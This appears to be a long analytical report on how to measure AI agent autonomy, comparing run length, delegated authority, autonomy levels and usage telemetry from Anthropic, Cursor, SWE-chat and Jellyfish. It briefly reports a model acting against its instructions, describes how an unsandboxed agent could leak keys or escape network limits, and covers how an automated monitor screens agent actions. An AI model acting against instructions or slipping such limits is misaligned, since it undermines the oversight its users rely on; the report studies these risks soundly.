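| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 10 hours, 900 tool calls | 20 seconds, 2 tool calls |
| Breadth of permissions | One copy of the code | The firm's bank account |
| Freedom | How to repair each fault | Whether to pay the invoice |
| Reversibility | The developer can delete the copy | The bank can't recover the $40,000 |

The test run is far more autonomous by any measure of run length. Yet most owners would want to hear about the payment beforehand and would be content to leave the test run unsupervised.

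People could reasonably disagree about how to rank these two agents. The test agent probably made more decisions than the payment agent, since it had to work out every repair. If the owner had typed in the amount and the account number, the payment agent would have had no discretion, but a wrong digit would have cost just as much. Ranking the payment higher gives more weight to permissions and reversibility than to discretion, while someone who mainly wants to know whether agents can follow plans of their own might rank the test run higher.

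Delegated authority has no natural unit. Run length in hours can be compared across products, but there is no agreed way to weigh access to medical records against the freedom to choose a research question. This is an advantage of run length, and probably one reason people quote it so often.

### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of units by asking what role the user plays. They describe five levels of autonomy and illustrate them with one agent, keeping its model, tools and environment the same. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

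| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the others |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for logins, access keys and sign-off on important choices |
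| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report; the user can read its logs or switch it off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks the user. At level 3, it might ask what the finished report should look like. At level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Both would count as one human intervention in a log, although the user chooses the format in the first case and only approves or rejects it in the second.

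Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the agent is the same at every level. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools available to the agent. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

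So their position is not quite the authority view. They would call the non-stop calculator highly autonomous, even though it has almost no delegated authority. An advocate of the authority view needs both of their concepts, which they combine in their proposal for "autonomy certificates". An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, the agent would need a new certificate.

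They also propose a way to measure autonomy, which they call assisted evaluation. Ordinary benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds alone. An assisted evaluation looks for the least user involvement with which the agent reaches a chosen success threshold:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks by itself. If it reaches the threshold on all of them, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user helps in the way a level 4 user would, by approving or rejecting actions.
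3. The user becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches the threshold. A record of what the user did then determines the level.

An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect and adjusting. The standby user can also be another AI.

Such a test would bear directly on Anthropic's claim of a deployment overhang because it examines how much help an agent needs, whereas run length depends on how long people happened to leave the agent alone. But the test doesn't quite match the definition. A very capable agent designed to consult the user often should be at level 2 or 3. If it carries on when nobody answers, and passes, the test puts it at level 5. The result shows how little supervision the agent could manage with, so an analyst would still need records of real use to find out how much it gets.

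The levels can also overstate how much an approver reduces risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can do so once a user approves. If approval takes a single click, they consider the two about equally risky. They also think developers may be justified in building a level 5 agent for a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The overnight test run could therefore be at the top of their scale and still be one of the safer uses of an agent.

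### Risk and autonomy scores for a million tool calls

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic tried to measure independence and consequences separately. Besides the autonomy ratings, Claude gave a risk score to each of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from customers' agents. A score of 1 meant that a failed action would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The table gives the average scores for some groups of similar actions.

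| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine checks on whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An agent may check a system without human prompting, but a mistake in one check rarely matters much. An agent that retrieves a patient's record on request acts less independently, but it exposes private information if it opens the wrong record. Ranking these two jobs by independence alone would give the system check higher priority for human review, even though the record retrieval needs it more.

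Anthropic chose these groups from the extremes, so they don't show that riskier actions generally involve less autonomy. Across the whole sample, risk scores were mostly low, while autonomy scores varied more widely. A few groups scored high on both. The riskiest of these, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

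Only 0.8 per cent of the calls in the sample (about 8,000) appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of runs that include such an action could be much higher. Suppose one agent edits a file 99 times and another makes a single payment. Then 1 per cent of the calls are irreversible, but half of the runs contain an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many calls in a row, such as coding.

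A figure this small is also sensitive to mistakes in the ratings. If Claude wrongly judged 1 per cent of the remaining calls to be reversible, the true share would be about 1.8 per cent, more than double the published figure. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment of the context and gave it no fixed criteria for each score. The researchers could not read the underlying customer data for privacy reasons, although they checked the method against internal data where possible.

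Claude also had access to only part of each customer's system. It classified 80 per cent of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent as having a human involved in some way. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore regards its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. Claude could also have missed some oversight, because a customer might review an agent's output later.

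These scores don't include duration, because Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code but rated risk on the API. The study therefore can't show whether turns longer than 45 minutes contained riskier actions than short ones.

### How a sandbox can lengthen a run

Narrower permissions sometimes make runs longer. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the programs an agent runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code. The user decides in advance which folders Claude's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach. Commands then run without a permission request unless they need something outside those limits.

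Limits on network access and on file changes are both necessary. If an agent's commands could reach any network address, an attacker who influenced the agent could have it send out the user's secret keys. If its commands could change any file, the agent could alter the system and escape the network limit.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its internal use. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. If the amount of work stayed the same and each request or stop ended a run, the average run would become 6.25 times as long (1 / 0.16) on Anthropic's figure and about 1.7 times as long (1 / 0.6) on Cursor's.

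Anthropic counted permission requests, while Cursor counted stops, which may include other kinds of interruption. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's sandbox works better. If Cursor's sandbox also removed 84 per cent of permission requests, and these made up 48 per cent of all stops, total stops would fall by 0.84 × 0.48, or about 40 per cent. Neither company says whether it compared similar tasks. On computers that supported Cursor's sandbox, about a third of requests to its agents ran in it, and the users who made those requests may have differed from the rest.

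A sandbox can increase or reduce an agent's authority, depending on how the user approved commands before. The agent gains authority if the user used to judge every request carefully, because many commands no longer need consent, and loses authority if the user used to auto-approve everything.

Many users fall between these cases and keep an allowlist, a list of commands the agent can run without asking. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, a post on the company's forum, explains that broad allowlists gave agents more permissions than anyone wanted. One entry that caused this was zsh, which can start almost any other program. Suppose a user with zsh on the list switches to a sandbox without network access. The agent can no longer send data anywhere or change files outside the project. But it can now run commands that were never on the list, so it stops less often and its runs get longer, even though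 it can affect less.

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists "limited autonomy" among the drawbacks of approving every command. Autonomy here means freedom from interruption, and a company can increase it while reducing what the agent can damage. Both companies also mention approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve. A user who does this has handed over much more authority than the number of approvals suggests.

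The effect of a sandbox on published figures again depends on the stopping rule. If a permission request ends a run, using a sandbox to remove requests makes runs longer. If the clock keeps running while the agent waits for an answer, removing requests can make turns shorter.

A sandbox can also add unproductive tool calls. In Cursor's tests, agents often kept retrying a blocked command without asking for wider permissions. Haugland reports that agents recovered much better once the harness identified which limit had caused the failure.

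Not every sandbox is as sealed as the one in the overnight example. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file-editing tools and connections to other services still run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic warns that isolation reduces the damage from a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk. An isolated agent can still ruin a project it is able to edit or, if it has network access, leak anything it can read.

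### Who directs the work

Permissions and risk scores reveal little about who decides what an agent should do. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions attributed individual decisions to the user or to Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, applies the question to the whole company and introduces the index on which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development.

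The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, with levels from AL0 to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", and a person only supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would have to identify a problem, determine what work the problem required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

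In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Since 26 per cent was at AL4 and none was at AL5, at least 64 per cent must have been at AL3. Most of the work was therefore still done under close human direction, even at a company where Claude had a part in nearly everything.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic produced the ratings. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

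This approach comes closer to measuring freedom over goals and methods than timing a run does. It captures little of the other parts of authority, because Claude could receive AL4 for leading either a harmless data analysis or a change to a critical system. Having Claude do both the investigation and the rating also risks shared errors. For example, both models might give Claude too much credit for work that an engineer planned in an unrecorded conversation.

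Outside evidence doesn't yet settle how much Claude contributes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

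Human direction limits an agent only if the agent follows it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model for long-running tasks that had acted against its instructions. A supervisor who relies on instructions alone may therefore have delegated more authority than they intended.

### Why length still matters

Someone who accepts this argument could still object that permissions determine what each tool call can do, while run length determines how many calls an agent can make before anyone checks. If each call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 18 per cent in a run of 24 calls and about 87 per cent in a run of 250.

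Real calls aren't independent, and irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. An agent in a properly sealed environment can make thousands of calls without affecting anything outside that environment. But once an agent has access to something valuable, a longer run gives it more opportunities to do harm. An agent that may spend up to $50 at a time without asking can spend $10,000 in 200 purchases. The owner could limit total spending, but would then be accepting that the number of actions matters.

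Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can also compound over many steps when no user intervenes. If the overnight agent misinterprets a test in its first hour, it may spend the next nine hours making repairs based on that mistake. The developer would then lose a night's work, even though nothing left the machine.

Time can change whether an action is reversible. If an agent puts the wrong price on a shop's website, the owner can correct it a minute later at almost no cost. If the error stays up all weekend, hundreds of customers may buy at that price. The agent took the same action in both cases, so a risk score for the tool call alone would not reflect the difference.

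Run length is only a rough guide to how long an agent's actions go unchecked. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The monitor therefore checks every step of a long run on that platform, but a person rarely reviews any of it.

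When nobody is monitoring an agent, its actions can go unreviewed for much longer than the run lasted. If the invoice agent finishes a two-minute run at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner first looks at 9 a.m. on Monday, the payment goes unreviewed for 63 hours.

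## Do other products and open data show the same rise?

Most of the evidence for longer runs comes from Anthropic's own records of Claude Code. If agents in general are running longer, other companies' products should show the same rise, and so should outside researchers' timings of Claude Code. A few sources allow this check, but most of them start in 2026, after the rise Anthropic reported, and some count something other than turns.

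### Steps per recorded run in 2024

LangSmith, a LangChain product, records each run of an AI application as a trace. LangChain's *State of AI 2024 Report* (2024) gives an average of 7.7 steps per trace for 2024, up from 2.8 in 2023. This looks like an early version of the rise in tool calls, but a step is a much looser unit than a tool call.

Any distinct operation in the trace counts as a step, including a call to a language model, a search through stored documents or a tool call. Suppose a developer writes a program that always searches a company's handbook, ranks the results, gives the best ones to a model and formats the model's answer. The trace could contain four steps, but the developer fixed their number and order in advance.

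Most of the growth probably came from programs like this. The average number of model calls per trace rose only from 1.1 to 1.4, while all other steps together rose from 1.7 to 6.3. If agents had been repeating the loop many more times, model calls would have risen much more.

In the same report, the share of traces that involved tool calls rose from 0.5 per cent in 2023 to 21.9 per cent in 2024. If traces without tools contained exactly one model call each, those with tools would have averaged 1 + 0.4 / 0.219, or about 2.8 model calls, enough for about two rounds of tool use and a closing message. So in 2024 many more applications began using tools, but a typical run was probably still very short.

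LangSmith's figure of 7.7 steps isn't comparable with Anthropic's later counts. LangSmith's customers build many kinds of applications, and the mix was changing quickly. In March 2024 LangChain released LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and by December 43 per cent of the organisations on LangSmith were sending traces from it. A framework that records the same work as smaller operations would also raise the number of steps.

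### An open collection of coding sessions

The SWE-chat collection is the best outside check on Anthropic's numbers, because other researchers can download the sessions and recount them. The September 2026 version contains 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from over 700 public repositories (online stores of a project's code and history).

Developers join by installing a free tool from the company Entire, which saves the transcript of each session alongside the code. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford search GitHub for public repositories that contain these transcripts. They download the transcripts, remove personal details and passwords, and filter out sessions that appear to come from bots.

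About 85 per cent of the data in the April version of SWE-chat came from Claude Code, and the rest came from OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Factory's Droid. SWE-chat is therefore mainly a check on Anthropic's description of its own product, and is much weaker evidence of whether other companies' agents behave the same way.

The developers are also unusual in that they adopted a new tool early and were willing to publish their conversations with an agent. Their projects are all public, so the collection has no private company code. A single repository supplies 16 per cent of the sessions. In April, Baumann and colleagues warned that many sessions came from the repository where Entire builds its own tool.

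That is a particular problem for trends. Entire only opened its tool to the public on 10 February 2026, so the January sessions probably came largely from its own engineers and a few early testers, while the March sessions came from a much wider group.

SWE-chat also misses many failures, because a transcript never reaches the repository if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The missing sessions can be hour-long runs or ten-second false starts, so it isn't clear whether their absence makes the recorded turns look too long or too short.

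### A stable median and an unstable tail

In the September version, the median Claude Code turn stayed at about 20 seconds from January to September, while the length of the longest turns fluctuated.

This is weaker support for longer runs than the paper's summary suggests. Baumann and colleagues wrote in April that agents were working autonomously "for longer", when they had data from January to March. The 99.9th percentile had climbed past 100 minutes in that data, and they described a clear upward trend. "For longer" fits those three months much better than the whole period to September.

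The climb may have been partly noise. The April version contained about 63,000 prompts from roughly 13 weeks, so an average week had around 4,100 Claude Code turns. Only about four of these would exceed the 99.9th percentile. The April chart used seven-day averages, so one developer with a few long jobs could move the line a long way. Anthropic has far more data, which makes this problem much less serious for its figures.

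The two versions of SWE-chat also don't seem to form a single series. The 90th percentile fell from below seven minutes in April to under a minute and a half in September, while the mean turn rose from 4.1 to 6.3 minutes for prompts about writing code and from 2.4 to 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing code.

The September means are hard to reconcile with the September percentiles. If the shortest 90% of turns last half a minute on average, the other 10% would have to average about 30 minutes for the overall mean to reach even 3.5 minutes. But the shortest turns in that 10% last under a minute and a half, and only one turn in a thousand exceeds 55 minutes. A few turns that lasted for days could explain the gap. The means and percentiles may also describe different sets of turns, since the percentiles cover only Claude Code and the means cover only some types of prompt.

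SWE-chat cannot test the best-known part of Anthropic's curve because its data only starts in January 2026, about when the curve peaks.

SWE-chat offers a clue about why some turns are long. When Baumann and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic in April, one group had notably long turns. It consisted mostly of very long prompts, many of which listed several tasks. A developer who puts five tasks in one message will get a longer turn than one who sends them in five messages, even if the agent does the same work with the same freedom.

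### More tool calls per prompt

In SWE-chat, tool call counts support a rise more strongly than turn durations do. The table shows ratios of the totals in each version. The last column estimates these ratios for the newer sessions by first subtracting the April totals from the September totals.

| | April version | September version | Added after April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 6,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
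| Prompts | 63,000 | 229,000 | 166,000 |
| Tool calls | 355,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,645,000 |
| Prompts per session | 10.5 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| Tool calls per session | 59 | 111 | 137 |
| Tool calls per prompt | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

On these figures, a prompt in the newer sessions led to about 1.8 times as many tool calls as a prompt in the older ones. The subtraction assumes that the September version kept all the April sessions and counted calls in the same way. If only the September version included calls by subagents, for example, some of the rise would come from that change.

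The number of repositories also more than tripled between the versions, so the newer sessions come from different people working on different projects. Some of the extra calls may also come from newer models reading more files for the same job. In April, about 31 per cent of all calls read or searched files, and about 22 per cent wrote or edited them.

The April version has one sign of growing delegation that doesn't depend on counting calls or minutes. Baumann and colleagues compared the code each developer saved with the code the agent had written. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code doubled over three months, from about 20 to over 40 per cent, while the median turn hardly changed. Some of this rise may again come from a shift in users from Entire's engineers to a wider public, but the measure does at least reflect who did the work.

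### Ten actions per prompt in Anthropic's larger sample

In the 400,000 sessions Anthropic studied, the average prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. SWE-chat's 8.7 calls per prompt is quite close, given how differently the two groups of users were selected.

The agreement makes it more likely that both numbers are roughly right for interactive use of Claude Code. It doesn't establish a rise, because Anthropic's figure of ten actions is a single average for October 2025 to April 2026. The average would be ten whether the number stayed steady or rose from seven to thirteen.

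Anthropic could check this quite easily, because it knows which month each session took place in. A monthly average of actions per prompt would extend the staff study's evidence to ordinary users, and separate averages for each kind of work would account for changes in the mix of tasks.

The average also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. When a script or schedule starts the agent, there may be nobody to send a second prompt. If those runs tend to be longer, the average over all uses of Claude Code would be higher than ten, and a move from interactive to automated work could lengthen runs without changing this study's figure.

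### Cursor's count of calls per session

Cursor's data are useful because its users can choose models from several companies. In a June 2026 copy of its usage report, the mean rose from about 114 tool calls per session on 1 March to 145 on 16 May, an increase of 27 per cent in eleven weeks. By November, Cursor (2026) no longer showed this series on the main page for its usage research.

But a session's total tool calls can rise just because the user sends more prompts. At 11.4 calls per turn, 10 turns make 114 calls and about 13 turns make about 145.

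This effect can be large in Claude Code. A typical session in Anthropic's study had about four turns of ten actions each, or about 40 actions. The average SWE-chat session had 111 tool calls, almost three times as many, because it had more prompts (about 13) and only slightly fewer calls per prompt.

Cursor's own data gives a reason people might prefer sessions with more turns. In June 2026 it looked at conversations with its cloud agents, which run on remote machines. About a third of one-turn conversations led to a pull request (a proposal to add finished changes to a project), compared with more than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns. Pull requests from the longer conversations were accepted slightly less often, at 59 per cent compared with 67 per cent. Multiplying the two rates for each group shows that about 22 per cent of one-turn conversations ended in accepted work,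 compared with at least 47 per cent of those with 12 or more turns.

This doesn't mean that sending more messages causes success. People probably give up quickly on conversations that start badly and continue those that are going well. Larger tasks may also need more discussion and be more likely to end in a pull request. Either way, a rise in calls per session could reflect more back-and-forth on productive work, which is almost the opposite of an agent working alone.

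The mean also gives a lot of weight to heavy users. The most engaged tenth of Cursor's users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If they also make two-thirds of all tool calls, and the number of sessions and everyone else's use stay fixed, a 41 per cent increase in their calls would raise the overall mean by 27 per cent. Heavy users are also much more likely to use subagents (81 per cent did on 29 June, compared with 15 per cent of users in the middle band), so the mean would rise further if it includes subagents' calls.

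Cursor has evidence that developers are giving agents more work. The number of AI edits per developer nearly tripled from the first week of January 2026, and the size of the median pull request more than doubled. A few enthusiasts are less likely to account for the second figure, because it is a median. But a large pull request can come from one long turn or thirty short ones, so its size is not a reliable measure of run length.

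### Findings with more than one source

The table lists the main claims about run length and the datasets that support them. Claude Code appears in most rows, so the confirmations are not fully independent.

| Claim | Support | Products covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The median turn lasts about a minute or less | Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues, Zed | Several coding agents |
| The median has stayed roughly flat | Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code |
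| About one turn in a thousand lasts 40 minutes or more | Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues, Jellyfish | Claude Code |
| A prompt leads to about nine or ten tool calls | Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues | Mostly Claude Code |
| Tool calls increased during 2026 | Baumann and colleagues (per prompt), Cursor (per session) | Claude Code and Cursor, on different measures |
| The longest turns nearly doubled in late 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code |
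| The longest series of tool calls doubled during 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code, Anthropic staff only |

The best-established finding is that the median turn is short. It holds in Anthropic's telemetry, in transcripts that outsiders can inspect, and in Zed's figures for six agents. Other sources confirm that Claude Code's longest turns are far longer than its typical ones, though the 99.9th percentile ranges from about 42 minutes in Anthropic's data to 94 in Jellyfish's.

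No independent source has confirmed the two figures that people quote most often as evidence of growing autonomy. The staff study and the study of the longest turns both rely on Anthropic's records of the same product, so neither independently confirms the other. The figures may still be accurate, since Anthropic had much more data than anyone else and the increase in tool calls during 2026 makes an earlier increase more plausible.

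There is even less evidence for agents used for work other than coding. LangChain's traces include many such applications, but they end in 2024 and measure length in steps. Anthropic can't reliably group the tool calls it sampled from customers' agents into runs, and its average of ten actions per prompt combines coding with writing and data analysis. This evidence doesn't justify claiming that customer service agents or research assistants now run for twice as long as they did a year ago.

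Another company could check whether its own product shows the late-2025 rise if it kept its records from that period. Cursor, for instance, could publish the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of turn length for each week from September 2025 to January 2026, for users who had joined before September. A similar rise at Cursor would suggest that the change was not specific to Claude Code. If Cursor's longest turns stayed the same length, Anthropic's result would more likely come from Anthropic's own models, software or customers.

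## How much of a long run is work and how much is waiting?

An agent may take an hour over a task because the task requires an hour of work, or because the agent spends most of that hour waiting for another program to finish. Telling these cases apart requires more than one measure of time. Wall-clock time is the total elapsed time, including waiting. Active time is the part of a run in which the agent is generating text or executing actions. Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task.

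Turn B in the example session lasted 52 minutes. Suppose that the agent spent 38 of those minutes waiting for tests to finish, and that a skilled programmer would need three hours for the same job. The turn then has a wall-clock time of 52 minutes, an active time of 14 minutes and a human-equivalent time of 180 minutes.

If the tests ran twice as fast, the wall-clock time would fall to 33 minutes and the other two would stay the same. If the agent worked twice as fast instead, its active time would fall to 7 minutes and the wall-clock time to 45. Waiting would make up 84 per cent of the turn, up from 73 per cent. So as models get faster, waiting will take up a larger share of each long run unless tests and builds speed up too.

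Waiting still reflects some autonomy, because the user was free for all 52 minutes and the agent read the test results and continued without a new instruction. But the length of the wait depends on the tests. If they had taken an hour longer, turn B would have lasted 112 minutes with no increase in the user's trust or the agent's work.

### What the longest runs were waiting for

Jellyfish, an engineering-analytics firm, has looked at what happens inside very long runs. Alongside its 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes for Claude Code turns, Jellyfish Research reports a median of 1 minute and a 95th percentile of 8. All of these are wall-clock times, which Jellyfish calculates as follows, with the start and end in seconds:

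wall minutes = (end − start) / 60 + 1

The formula adds a minute to every turn, so even a turn that starts and ends at the same recorded time counts as one minute long. The median of 1 minute is the lowest value the formula can produce. It is consistent with the medians of 20 and 45 seconds in other Claude Code data, but it would probably stay the same if the typical turn took half as long. The added minute makes almost no difference to a 94-minute turn.

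The rule for ending a turn matters more for long turns. Jellyfish ends a turn just before the next minute in which the user does something, and its wall minutes include gaps when Claude Code was inactive. Applied literally, this would count as an hour-long turn if the agent finished in five minutes while its user was at lunch for an hour. But Jellyfish also describes a turn as a stretch of consecutive active minutes, which would exclude the lunch break. If some breaks were counted, they could help explain why Jellyfish's 99.9th percentile is more than twice Anthropic's 42 minutes.

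Jellyfish examined a small sample of the longest runs. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated system to build and test the code. Another ran a scheduled job that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Jellyfish thought this second agent behaved more like a bot than an agent.

Jellyfish also measures active minutes, which are minutes in which Claude Code sent at least one signal. If the checking job sent signals only when it checked, three hours of it would contain about 18 active minutes. Percentiles for active minutes would be a simple way to show how much of the 94 minutes was waiting, but Jellyfish doesn't give them.

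Among 341 very long sessions in which people were building new features, those on user interfaces and data pipelines seemed to run long mainly because of idle waits, for example while a full set of interface tests ran. Sessions that connected a program to outside services often involved waiting for those services. Sessions on login and access features had the least idle time, and the agent spent longer in them developing security measures and handling unusual cases.

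Jellyfish inferred these reasons from the text that accompanied the code changes, so they are weaker evidence than a timed record. They make it likely that waiting is common in long turns, but they don't show whether it typically takes up a quarter of the turn or three quarters.

### Whether long runs produce more

Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. It compares turns below the 90th percentile of duration with those above the 99.9th, and counts commits (saved sets of code changes) and merged (accepted) pull requests.

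| Average per turn | Below the 90th percentile | Above the 99.9th percentile | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | 0.020 | 0.404 | About 20-fold |
| Merged pull requests | 0.016 | 0.178 | About 11-fold |

Duration rises by more than either of these. The median is at the one-minute floor, so at least half of all turns count as one minute. The other turns in the shorter group last at most 8 minutes, the 95th percentile. The average for the shorter group is therefore at most (0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 8) / 0.9, or about 4.1 minutes. Turns in the longest group last at least 94 minutes, about 23 times that.

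On these figures, the longest turns produce at least 12 per cent fewer commits per minute than those in the shorter group, and fewer than half as many merged pull requests. The real gap is probably wider, because few turns in the shorter group will be close to 8 minutes. The calculation assumes that both sets of figures describe similar turns, but Jellyfish's commit data covers only companies that connected their GitHub accounts, while its duration data also covers others.

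A developer may not care how many commits an agent makes per minute. If one message leads to twenty times as many commits, and reviewing them takes less than twenty times as long, the developer benefits. Jellyfish's figures support a claim about output per message much better than one about output per hour.

The longest turns averaged 0.404 commits, so at least about 60 per cent of them had no commit attributed to them. Some will have produced work that the developer committed in a later turn, and some will have answered a question that needed no code. The average also doesn't show whether length caused the extra output, since people presumably give an agent longer jobs when they want more code.

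Jellyfish's finding about supervision has a similar problem. Jellyfish classes supervision as low when the human is active for no more than 30 per cent of the time. In the shorter group, 9 per cent of turns meet that condition, compared with 83 per cent of the longest turns. But if every user spent one minute typing a request, that minute would be half of the total when the agent worked for one minute and about 1 per cent when it worked for 94. Longer turns would then look less supervised even if every user behaved the same way.

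Jellyfish also has a commercial interest here. It sells tools for measuring how engineering teams work, and companies have more reason to buy them if they believe that long agent runs are valuable and worth tracking. That is a reason to be more cautious about its conclusion on productivity than about its measurements.

### Different rules for idle time

Other researchers handle idle time differently. In the SWE-chat collection of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues exclude idle periods of more than two minutes from a session's running time. They state no such rule for turns, which they time from the user's prompt to the agent's response, so a turn's recorded time can be longer than that of the session containing it.

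Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measure the active running time of OpenAI's Codex. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and remove longer ones because the agent is often paused or waiting for the user.

The table applies these rules to turn B, assuming the log records nothing while the tests run. The total wait is 38 minutes whether the agent waits once or many times.

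| Measure, in minutes | One wait of 38 minutes | Two waits of 19 minutes | 19 waits of 2 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat turn time | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Turn B's share of SWE-chat session time | 14 | 14 | 52 |
| Codex active time | 14 | 52 | 52 |

"Active time" can therefore include a lot of waiting. The job that checked something every ten minutes would count as active throughout under the Codex rule, because none of its gaps reaches 30 minutes. Under Jellyfish's definition, it could count as active for only a tenth of the time.

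A short cut-off removes more idle time but may also remove a slow test that the agent started and needs, while a long one keeps the test along with time when the user is away. Recording when each program starts and stops would work better than any cut-off, because an analyst could then separate the agent's waits for software from its waits for people, as SyFI does.

How Anthropic treats a pause in the middle of a turn is less clear. The main text of its Claude Code study doesn't list permission requests among the events that end a turn, so on a literal reading, time Claude spends waiting for approval to run a command would count toward the turn's length. Three minutes of work plus a 45-minute wait for an absent user would make a 48-minute turn, which would exceed the 99.9th percentile because the agent couldn't proceed alone.

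Anthropic's monitoring tools can record time waiting for permission separately, so the company may well have the data to subtract it. If the published durations include this waiting time, the increase in the longest turns could be partly due to users replying more slowly. The increase could also understate growth in uninterrupted work, since people who switch to auto-approve no longer have these waits in their turns.

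### Why averages can be so long

Waiting may also explain why SWE-chat's mean turn lengths of 3.5 and 6.3 minutes are so much higher than its percentiles suggest. Suppose the shorter half of turns last 20 seconds each, the next 40 per cent last a minute and a half, and those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles average 8 minutes. Together, these turns would contribute about 1.6 minutes to the overall mean. For the mean to reach 3.5 minutes, the longest one turn in a thousand would have to average about 32 hours, and for it to reach 6.3 minutes, about 79 hours.

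Many three-day turns seem more likely to come from sessions left open on forgotten computers than from agents working the whole time, though an agent could work that long. Others may come from unanswered questions. A question doesn't end a turn in SWE-chat, so if the agent asks something on Friday and the user replies on Monday, the whole weekend can count towards the turn.

The comparison between activities hints that waiting for answers lengthens turns. Agents asked questions in 6.8 per cent of turns about writing code and 2.7 per cent of turns about understanding or testing it, and the writing turns were also longer on average. But writing code may simply take longer. If the averages include agents other than Claude Code, there may also have been no turns made enormous by waiting. Baumann and colleagues could settle the matter by republishing the averages with idle time removed.

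### Five human hours and 42 machine minutes

Human-equivalent time comes up most often in comparisons with METR's estimates of AI capability. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this with the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which was about 42 minutes.

METR's five-hour estimate is based on how long a person would need for a task, while the 42 minutes is how long the software ran, so the difference between them doesn't show that Claude could work alone for another four hours. If Claude could finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, a user could delegate tasks at the full length of METR's estimate and never see a turn last 42 minutes.

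In Anthropic's case of the crashing training jobs, the agent ran for about two hours and did work estimated to take a person two to three days. With eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 hours of human work per hour of running time. At that rate, a 42-minute turn would contain 5.6 to 8.4 hours of human work, more than METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. Anthropic chose this case as an example of success, so ordinary turns probably have a much lower ratio. A 42-minute turn spent mostly waiting could correspond to ten minutes of human work.

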